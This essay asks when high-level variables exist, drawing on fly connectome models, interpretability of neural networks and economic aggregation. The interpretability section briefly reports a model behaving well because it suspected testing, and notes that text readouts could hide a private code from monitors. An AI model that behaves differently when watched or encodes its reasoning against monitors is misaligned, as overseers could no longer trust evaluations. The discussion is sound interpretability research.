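*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) combined the fly's wiring with a hypothesis about what problem the circuit solves. The researchers trained a network with this wiring to detect moving objects in videos, and its predictions for individual neurons matched recordings from real flies. The match supports the hypothesis that the circuit detects motion, although the researchers assumed this from the start. It also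 shows how a correct idea at Marr's top level can make up for measurements that nobody has.

Members of the same team presented a model of walking at a neuroscience conference in November 2026. According to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), they connected the fly's nerve cord to 96 simulated leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. When they prompted the digital fly to turn, neurons running down from the brain produced patterns like those in living flies. Activating these neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn left or right.

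Lifelike movement alone would have been much weaker evidence. In March 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of a simulated brain controlling a virtual body. Its own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, calls the fly a work in progress. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes a pointed reply that biologist Bing Wen Brunton's team published two weeks later. The team connected a roundworm's wiring to a fly's body and trained the combination, and the worm's network learned to drive it.

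If the wrong animal's wiring can produce the movement, the movement doesn't show that the right animal's wiring explains it. Training may have produced most of the result, as it did when flexible mappings made random networks appear to contain an algorithm. Two better tests are whether a model predicts recordings not used to build it, and whether it does worse with different wiring. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* calls for the first kind of test, such as checking whether the moving patch of activity in the fly's compass appears in the simulation.

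Some connectome researchers say that more data won't be enough. *Circuit analysis of the Drosophila brain using connectivity-based neuronal classification* (2023) calls a complete wiring diagram necessary, but describes the lack of a quantitative definition of neuron types as a fundamental obstacle. Without that definition, researchers are missing a high-level variable. Flies may also be a favourable case, because their wiring varies little between individuals, while learning shapes more of what a mammal's cortex does.

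### One simplification among several

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta doubts that the brain has a correct high-level description to be discovered. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she argues that order appears at many scales in the brain, so no level is privileged. Neuroscientists make the brain manageable by describing it mathematically, breaking it into simple parts, or comparing it to something they understand better, such as a computer. They also simplify what the brain does by anaesthetising the animal or limiting it to one task. She concludes that the stable relationships they find are partly products of how they investigate. She calls this view *haptic realism* because people learn about an object through touch by handling it.

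Chirimuuta doesn't think this makes neuroscience arbitrary. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, she describes idealisation as a way of isolating the causes that people most want to control. Her view fits the whisker formula well, since the formula holds for an anaesthetised rat but needs more features when the rat explores. It fits the fly's compass less well, because the ring is part of the fly's anatomy whether or not anyone runs an experiment, and the fly needs to know its heading for its own purposes.

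In *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, Burnston (2024) thinks that Chirimuuta treats scientific frameworks as too separate and too fixed. Modern theories of learning from reward drew on the older idea of the conditioned reflex, and artificial networks for vision drew on ideas from early studies of the visual cortex. If each framework were only a different convenient simplification, it would be hard to see why they combine so productively. Burnston also notes that Chirimuuta says outright that the brain is not a computer, although on her own view she could say so only from within another framework. Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, questions the inference that an account fails to explain because it simplifies. The gas law supports this doubt, since it simplifies drastically and still explains.

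### Keeping the differences

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that models should include more of the brain's complexity. They say simple descriptions work best when a system's parts are identical and either regularly arranged, as in a crystal, or so disordered that averages are enough, as in a gas. Neurons differ from one another and have irregular connections, so neither kind of simplification is safe. Brain processes also run on very different timescales. In Alzheimer's disease, toxic proteins spread over years, while the disturbed activity behind the symptoms lasts from milliseconds to about a second. A model of only one of these processes can't explain how the disease impairs thought.

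They recommend large simulations that include how brain regions differ in their cell types, chemical receptors and active genes. Their best example is the Virtual Epileptic Patient, which uses a patient's own data to estimate where in the brain seizures begin. By contrast, they say, simpler models of brain rhythms have yet to produce a concrete medical application.

Adding detail raises the same problem as the detailed model of the frog-embryo oscillator, which fit well but revealed very little. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues warn that modellers may keep adjusting hidden parameters until the expected behaviour appears. They also concede that copying a system in full is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. They judge that the Human Brain Project, which tried to simulate a whole brain from its neurons upwards, failed to deliver what it had promised, despite some notable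 results at small scales.

How much variety a model should keep seems to depend on the question. Seven neurons with very different shapes responded to a whisker touch in essentially the same way, and identical model neurons were enough to predict which cells a fly needs for feeding. But locating the source of one patient's seizures requires details about that patient. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues suggest that computers could make this choice by starting from a model with all the available detail and removing whatever doesn't help explain the data. In 2025 they expected this to become feasible within decades.

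## Neural networks: neurons, directions, features or circuits

Unlike neuroscientists, who are limited by what they can record from a brain, researchers who study artificial neural networks can inspect and change everything in them. They still disagree about which units to describe a network in.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer of the network adds to these numbers, and *neurons* compute much of what it adds. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results and passes the total through a simple function to get a single number, its *activation*.

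### Neurons and directions

The neuron is the obvious unit. You can learn what a neuron does by running the network on many inputs and seeing what the ones that activate it most have in common. Neurons are also not an entirely arbitrary choice, because the network applies its activation function to each one separately. If you rotated the coordinates before that step, the network would compute something different.

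Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic. One in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who worked on some of the early studies, recalls two results from 2023. In one study, a rater scored the neurons of a small language model out of 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the other, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, an automated method found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable even by its most generous measure.

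A concept may instead correspond to a direction. If you treat the activations in a layer as the coordinates of a point, a direction can involve many neurons, as in the earlier example of two answers stored on tilted axes. To find a direction for truthfulness, you could average the network's activity over true statements and subtract the average over similar false ones. This assumes that concepts add up. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give an example in which "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3], "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], and "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

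The method finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. A direction can also carry information without affecting the network's output. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode grammatical properties they don't need for their task.

### Three concepts on two neurons

A network may have more concepts to store than it has neurons. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that it copes by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Take two neurons and three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

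$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To check for a concept, a later layer can multiply each neuron's activity by the matching coordinate of that concept's direction, add the two products and set any negative sum to zero. If only the first concept is present, the sums for the three concepts are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0. The check works equally well when only the second or only the third concept is present. But both neurons are polysemantic. The first has activity 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for either of the others, and the second has activity 0.87 for one of those other two and −0.87 for the other.

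The checks become inaccurate when concepts occur together. If only the first two are present, the checks detect each at half strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out. When each concept occurs independently 1% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 1% of the cases where any concept is present. When each occurs 50% of the time, the figure is 57%. Superposition is therefore worthwhile for rare concepts, since a network that gave each neuron its own concept would have no room for the third.

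Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that store five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If the five directions are evenly spaced, the sum of two that aren't neighbours points in exactly the same direction as the one between them. Large networks have many more dimensions, so directions can overlap much less. In 5,000 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 0.014, compared with 0.5 in the triangle.

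A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes of polysemanticity, including the case where the concepts are at right angles to one another but tilted relative to the neurons. A rotation would fix that. Superposition is harder to undo because there are more concepts than dimensions, and a rotation can't add dimensions.

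### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the activity of a layer is a squashed version of a much longer list, most of whose entries are zero at any moment. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to recover the list. From the activity $x$ it computes a longer list $h$, and from $h$ it rebuilds the activity:

$$h = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, h + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the following as small as possible, with the columns of $W_d$ kept at length 1:

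$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises using many entries of $h$ at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this second penalty. Each entry of $h$ is a *feature*, and its column of $W_d$ is the feature's direction.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the method on a one-layer language model and extracted many interpretable features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied it to InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers had found neurons that detect curves at many angles, with some angles missing. The features included detectors for some of the missing angles and split some of the polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Features can also affect behaviour. When Anthropic boosted one for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model Claude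 brought up the bridge whatever the subject.

But the penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn units the network doesn't have. Suppose every picture contains one of three colours and one of three shapes, and the network stores each of the six in its own direction, with all the directions of length 1 and at right angles. An autoencoder with six features, one for each direction, needs two of them for each picture, with a total activation of 2. An autoencoder with nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one, with an activation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Both can rebuild the activity exactly, but the penalty is lower for the nine combinations.

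Patrick Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that something like this happens in real language models. They trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on the same activity and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some features did the same job as one already there. Others improved the reconstruction of the activity, which showed that the smaller autoencoder had been missing something. Leask and colleagues then trained another autoencoder on the directions of the features, and it split many of them into parts. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". No size gave the one correct list, because small autoencoders missed features and large ones contained compounds. Leask and colleagues suggested choosing the size to suit the task.

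Hu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which separately trained autoencoders learned different features but roughly the same subspaces. The stable unit may therefore be a group of directions with no single right way to divide it into features.

Later results lowered expectations further. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, and lie detectors built on features generally did no better than simpler methods. The usual summary scores often can't distinguish features that a network has learned from those that an autoencoder finds in a network with random weights.

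### Circuits

Even a perfect list of features wouldn't show what the network does with them. A *circuit* is a set of units and connections that together carry out a task. To find one, researchers trace which units influence which others on a particular input, then check the result by suppressing some of those units.

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes an example from March 2025. Anthropic gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude answered with a rhyming line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that Claude was already representing possible rhymes at the line break, before it wrote the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Claude ended the line with "habit".

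Circuits inherit any fault in the units they connect. Several incompatible circuits may pass the same tests, and it is unclear where one circuit stops and another begins. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to describe circuits as things that training selects, much as evolution selects organisms. The essay ends up treating what counts as a circuit as the main problem, though it had at first seemed a detail.

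In studies that Hu and colleagues cite, a circuit's algorithm stayed about the same during training and across models of different sizes, although the components that carried it out changed. For those tasks, the algorithm's steps were a better high-level description than the components.

### Curves

Some quantities don't fit along a straight line. Language models, for example, tend to arrange the months in a ring, with January next to December. A straight path from January to July passes through the centre of the ring, which is equally far from every month and represents none of them. The activity in between is only sensible if the path follows the ring.

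*The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, demonstrates this with a simulated car in a valley. Researchers trained a network to predict the next image from the current one and a push to the left or right. The network's internal states for different positions of the car lay along a curve. When the researchers fitted this curve and moved the network's state along it, the car in the predicted image travelled smoothly over the hills. When they moved the state in a straight line, the image became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to another place because the line had crossed a different part of the curve.

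Goodfire argues that sparse autoencoders "shatter" such shapes. One curved surface in a language model organises words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An autoencoder split it into 23 features, with automatic labels such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", and descriptions of triangles. None of the labels is about rhyme, which becomes obvious only to someone who sees the whole surface.

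The demonstration with the car is convincing because the researchers changed the network's state and got the predicted result. But they also knew the car's position in every image. Without those positions, finding points along a curve would show that the network tracks something, but not what it tracks. And if researchers allow curves of any complexity, they have the same problem as with the flexible mappings, which let them find an algorithm even in an untrained network.

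### Roles and fillers

Adding up concepts also loses their arrangement. If a sentence is the sum of its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same representation. McCoy and colleagues test an old proposal for how a network could keep them apart. Each word is a *filler* that occupies a *role*, such as subject or object. Fillers $f_i$ and roles $r_i$ both have vectors, and the representation is

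$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other to get a table. In the simplest case, the letters A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, and each role has its own slot, so CA becomes [3, 1] and AC becomes [1, 3]. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the structure may not be visible in the raw numbers.

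To test the idea, McCoy and colleagues trained a model of exactly this form to imitate a network's internal representations. They then fed the imitations to the rest of the original network and checked whether it still gave the right answers. It mostly did, both for small networks that manipulate lists and for seven language models. Editing a representation also changed the network's behavior. After they moved "clever" from one role to another in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the sentence had described the lawyer as clever.

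There is good evidence that the structure belongs to the network and wasn't supplied by the imitation, as it was by the flexible mappings. Those mappings failed on names that hadn't appeared in their training data, whereas the imitation could handle "scientist" as the subject of a sentence even though it had been trained on the word only in other roles. However, the researchers had to propose the roles. For sentences, arithmetic and computer code, they could borrow them from grammar, mathematics and programming, but nobody has an equivalent for most of what a language model does.

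### Neurons again

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued that the field was wrong to give up on neurons. In newer models a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive, so he counts the two signs separately and calls each a *pole*. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

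His evidence begins with the cat-and-car neuron. He looked at the pictures again for a single thing they might have in common and saw a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that pool-table corners and the front of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision of the essay two weeks later clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, through the shape they share.

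People are good at inventing a common theme for any set of pictures, so the pool table and the train matter more than the cats. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a similar example from Cammarata about a language model. One neuron fired on "pr", on strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and on some Bengali. The strings turned out to be encoded words containing "pr", and the Bengali also contained "pr" once translated.

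He explains most of the remaining untidiness by what he calls *recursive generalisation*. A neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Only someone who knows the neuron's history would see how these patterns are related.

Cammarata's view and superposition make different, testable predictions about a network with too few neurons. Superposition predicts that it will pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, while Cammarata predicts that it will learn broader concepts. He trained image classifiers over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones did learn broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds. He also found that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design, with the same size and training data, made 99–100%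 of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

Cammarata also re-examined the original evidence for superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. No later part of the network recovers the car feature from that combination. In the three-concept example, this would be like storing the concepts 120 degrees apart and never running the checks.

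### How clean is clean?

The 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, as Mowshowitz points out, because they come from different models, tools and standards. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a better comparison. Cammarata used modern AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure. He now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The network hasn't changed, so the whole increase comes from better tools and a different standard, and nobody has measured how much comes from each.

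Cammarata says the figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before you ignore it. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting poles instead of whole neurons also makes the network look cleaner, because a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

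In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the judgement with measurement. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Another model, given only this description, could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

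Using an explanation to write new inputs that make the neuron fire is strong evidence for it, because a vague theme wouldn't be enough. The judge's 95% accuracy is weaker evidence if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly flag about one and wrongly flag about 50.

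Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Whether a unit has one meaning can therefore depend on whether you look at its inputs or its outputs.

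In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai tested the claim about weak activations on 23 models. They measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in error at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the other three families, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. The group hasn't yet tested the 90% figure.

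### What the claim does to the argument

If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years looking for better units when they already had good ones. That would weaken the third step of Wentworth's argument, that the right variables are missing, at least for the parts of a network. Wentworth would also lose one of his examples, because he took polysemantic neurons as a sign that researchers had chosen the wrong units. Cammarata's account fits the fourth step better, since it holds that the network's own mechanisms determine the units and that researchers went wrong by imposing others.

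But a list of clearly labeled parts is still a low-level description. Someone who knew what every neuron in the largest Gemma model responded to would still have to follow 286,000 of them for each token, and about 41 billion pairs that might interact. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries about combinations of neurons. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

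Cammarata hopes that the work will get easier, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He also expects a human concept such as deception to break up into smaller pieces inside the network. If it does, researchers will have to find out which pieces matter and how they combine, which is the kind of problem Wentworth had in mind. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Media Monitor* (2026), estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

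The texts that researchers test on also limit what they can conclude. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one aim of interpretability research was to foresee problems in untested situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

### Usefulness without a full account

Two of the largest groups in the field have been paying more attention to practical uses, which don't always require a full account. Nanda described Google DeepMind's change in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team now picks problems that matter for safety and judges its methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks with today's models. One task might be to get a model to reveal a secret researchers trained it to keep.

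One of the cases that influenced him was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved well in tests for misconduct, but it often wrote that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed directions associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more. They learned something important about the test results with one of the oldest and simplest tools available, without knowing how the model recognizes a test.

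Anthropic also reports that its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models. Some of these methods describe a model's inner workings in plain language, which makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) show that the team was still developing sparse autoencoders, an older tool, in June 2026.

Neurons can be useful in this way too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they needed no training and steered models about as well as trained methods did.

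Neither group has shown that a full account is impossible, and the change doesn't refute Wentworth, because incremental work can be sensible when it meets an immediate need, even if it doesn't solve the underlying problem. But the change does mean that the groups with the best access to large models have found useful work they can do without the missing abstractions.

### Activity translated into text

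One of the plain-language methods is the *natural language autoencoder*, for which Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own internal states into readable text. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed form, which here is the text.

A readout like this might be an abstraction of the network or only a good guess about it. If a model has just read "What is the capital of France?" and the readout is "thinking about Paris", anyone could have written that from the question. To show that the readout depends on the network's state, researchers can compare it with the guesses of a model given only the question. The useful cases are those where the two differ, for instance when the readout includes a suspicion that appears nowhere in the conversation.

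Rebuilding the activity from the text is a stronger test. If the network works as well with the rebuilt activity as with the original, the text contains the information that the rest of the network uses. But the words may not mean what they seem to. Two networks trained together could develop a private code in which "blue heron" stands for an intention to lie, and the rebuilt activity would be just as accurate.

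Editing the text would expose such a code. In the network that adds 1, 2 and 3, the readout after two numbers might be "the total so far is 3". If we change the 3 to a 9, rebuild the activity from the edited text and let the network continue, it should answer 12. A readout that passes many such tests is an abstraction in the sense used here, and not only a prediction of what the model later does, because it drops most of the detail and can still be used to work out what interventions will do.

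Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that readable stand-ins for a network can introduce the explainer's own concepts. Text is especially prone to this because it can use only words people already have. If a network relies on a variable that no human language has a word for, the nearest phrase may read fluently but describe the variable incorrectly.

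A readout also describes only one moment, while an explanation has to cover what would happen in others. Pafla and colleagues compare two ways of deciding whether a patient with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. A simple score gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised blood marker and half a point for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is clearly another cause. It refers anyone with at least 2 points. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a raised marker would bring the total to 2.5, so the staff can see exactly what would reverse the decision. When they ask a chatbot what would reverse it, the chatbot gives sensible reasons that change from one answer to the next.

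Readouts of a network's activity could have the same weakness even if each one is accurate, because the words in one readout need not have a fixed relation to the words in the next. A monitor that only raises an alarm does not need such relations. But an engineer who wants to know whether the alarm will still work after further training needs to know what the network's state depends on, and even many accurate readouts may not reveal that.

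## Economies: when totals and averages can stand for individuals

Economists can sometimes prove that a high-level variable doesn't exist, whereas biologists can only report that they haven't found one. Suppose two households share an income of 100. The first always spends 80% of its income on apples and the second 20%. If they split the income equally, they spend 40 + 10 = 50 on apples. If the first household gets 80 and the second gets 20, they spend 64 + 4 = 68. Total income is the same in both cases, so nobody can work out spending on apples from the total alone.

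In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when the total is enough. If it has to work for every way of dividing the income, each household's demand must have the form

$$D_i(p, y_i) = a_i(p) + b(p)\,y_i$$

where $p$ stands for the prices and $y_i$ for the household's income. The term $a_i$ can differ between households, but $b$ can't, so everyone, rich or poor, has to spend an extra dollar in the same way. For example, suppose both households spend half their income on apples, and the first spends a further 10 whatever its income. They then spend 60 in total under either split.

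Real people don't meet this condition, since a billionaire spends less of an extra dollar on bread than a pensioner does. Even the fixed differences between households are a problem if income can be split very unequally, because a household with no income can't spend 10 on apples. Jackson and Yariv (2018) explain in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that Gorman's condition essentially leaves two possibilities. Either everyone has the same tastes and divides their income in the same proportions at every income level, or everyone spends all their extra income on the same single good.

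Total income also predicts spending on apples if the split between households never changes. If the two original households always have equal incomes, they spend half the total on apples. An economist could use this rule for years without an error, until a tax moved income from one household to the other. (Total cholesterol failed in the same way.) Tracking the total income of each kind of household would keep the prediction correct after the tax. If there are a million households of each kind, they spend $0.8\,Y_1 + 0.2\,Y_2$ on apples, where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the total incomes of the two groups. These two numbers predict total spending on apples as well as two million separate incomes would, but somebody has to discover which groups matter.

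### Markets with a hidden state

The same arithmetic shows why Wentworth couldn't find the utility function of a market. Suppose Alice keeps 80% of her wealth in Apple shares and the rest in Google, while Bob does the reverse. Alice starts with 80 Apple shares and 20 Google shares, and Bob starts with 20 Apple and 80 Google. If the two shares have the same price, neither wants to trade.

An outsider then sells 50 shares of each company to the market for almost nothing. If Alice buys them, she and Bob trade until an Apple share is worth about 1.7 Google shares. If Bob buys them, an Apple share ends up worth about 0.6 Google shares. The market holds 150 shares of each company in both cases, so a utility function that depended only on those totals would give the same price in both.

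Wentworth described a similar case on the AXRP podcast, without the numbers. In *Why Subagents?*, he calls the distribution of wealth the market's hidden state. Nobody can use this hidden state to drain the market of money, because Alice and Bob each refuse any deal that leaves them worse off. The theorems that seemed to guarantee a utility function assume that the path taken doesn't matter.

Soares disagreed, and wrote up the argument in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. He thinks the state looks hidden only to someone who tracks total holdings. A market could have consistent preferences over who owns what, which is a larger description, like the two group incomes. Wentworth replied that even then the market would pass up gains. Suppose one deal would take 1 pepper from Alice and give Bob 2 mushrooms, and another would give Alice 3 peppers and take 2 mushrooms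 from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained 2 peppers and Bob would have lost nothing, and she could have given him one of the peppers.

Soares answered that sufficiently capable traders would find a way to accept both deals and share the gain. Wentworth later agreed, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and Lorell argue that traders who can sign contracts have a reason to promise in advance not to veto such deals. They would keep adding contracts until the group acted like a single utility maximiser. The argument assumes that the traders agree about which offers are likely and that their bargaining doesn't break down. Some economists deny that markets have a utility function, and Wentworth and Lorell challenge them to explain why nobody is getting rich by arranging the missing contracts.

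One answer is that millions of strangers can't easily negotiate and enforce such contracts. Soares accepts that many existing systems pass up certain gains, so Wentworth's original result probably still describes today's markets better. Even if traders had every contract they wanted, their joint utility function would depend on the bargain they struck, so nobody could work it out from their tastes alone.

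### What follows from individual rationality

One might hope that if every person behaves rationally, the economy as a whole must at least follow simple laws. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how little follows. They studied *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, lists the only three properties that carry over from individuals to the total:

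- It has no sudden jumps as prices change.
- The value of everything people want to buy equals the value of everything they want to sell.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu proved that no other properties of individual demand necessarily carry over to the total. For any function with these properties and any price floor above zero, there is a group of textbook consumers whose total excess demand matches the function at all prices above the floor.

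The excess demand for apples could therefore be zero at three different prices, say 1, 2 and 4 loaves of bread. Suppose people want more apples than there are when the price is just above 2, and fewer when it is just below. If shortages push prices up and gluts push them down, a small rise from 2 sends the price to 4, and a small fall sends it to 1. An economist who wants to predict the effect of a tax by comparing the balance of supply and demand before and after it needs a further assumption to exclude such cases.

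Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that total demand can take almost any form even when everyone has identical preferences and nearly identical incomes.

The theorem limits what economists can deduce from individual rationality, but it doesn't show that real economies behave that erratically. The ways people differ can make their combined behavior more regular. Werner Hildenbrand found in 1983 that if each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, even if some individuals' demand doesn't. Kirman considers that income distribution unrealistic, though Hildenbrand later found other reasons to expect the same result. Jean-Michel Grandmont gave an example in which widely varied preferences produce a single, stable equilibrium. His consumers don't have to be rational, as long as they stay within their budgets.

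Grandmont's example is closer to the physics of a gas than to the usual method in economics. The order comes from the variety of the parts, and how each person decides has little effect on it.

### The Lucas critique

A relation between totals can hold for decades and fail as soon as a government relies on it. Robert Lucas made this criticism of economists' forecasting models in 1976, and unemployment and inflation are the standard example. Suppose that

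$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $u$ is the unemployment rate in per cent, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. Unexpected inflation makes workers cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more of them.

Suppose inflation varies unpredictably around 2% for years, and people expect 2%. An economist plots the data and finds that unemployment is half a point lower for each extra point of inflation. The government then holds inflation at 6%, hoping to cut unemployment from 5% to 3%. This works until people come to expect 6%, and then unemployment returns to 5%.

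The economist's two variables were enough to forecast unemployment under the old policy but not to predict the effects of a new one, because they left out expected inflation, which had stayed constant in the data. Adding expected inflation fixes the problem in this example. But people form their expectations partly by watching what the government does, so Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy doesn't change, such as what people want and what firms can produce.

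### The representative agent

Economists couldn't solve models with millions of different people, so most used a single *representative agent* whose choices stand for everyone's. According to Jackson and Yariv, this became standard practice after Lucas's critique.

Kirman objects that a representative agent can fail in the way Lucas warned about. Economists choose an agent that matches the totals before a policy changes, but if the policy affects people differently, the same agent may not match the totals afterwards. For example, a representative household that always spends half its income on apples would no longer match the totals after the tax on the two original households. Kirman's own example is a rule that limits how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The rule constrains only some investors, so a representative investor chosen beforehand gives misleading predictions.

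The representative can also have the wrong preferences. In a numerical example that Jerison constructed in 1984, a representative's choices exactly match the combined choices of two people, but it prefers one situation to another when both people have the opposite preference. An economist who used the representative to choose between policies could recommend the one that everybody likes less.

Tests of such models are also hard to interpret, since a model may fail only because it treats many people as one. In the United States, total consumption responded less to changes in income than economists expected of a single far-sighted consumer. Kirman cites a model in which this puzzle disappears once the economy contains people of different ages who are otherwise identical. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) simulated varied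 households and asked what single household would account for the resulting totals. That household would need tastes that kept changing, or that broke the usual rule that people value each extra unit less the more they have. Economists often find the same oddities when they fit a single household to American data.

Jackson and Yariv prove a more general result about when the average satisfaction of a varied population equals the satisfaction that one person of the same type would get from average consumption. If this has to hold however consumption is distributed, everyone must value each extra unit equally, so everyone must be indifferent to risk. Even when everyone has the same consumption, the person who represents them may have to be of a different type. Suppose half the population has a constant risk aversion of 0.2 and the other half has 0.8. The average of their utility functions has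 a risk aversion of 0.76 when consumption is 0.01, 0.5 when it is 1, and 0.24 when it is 100, so no single person with constant risk aversion can represent them.

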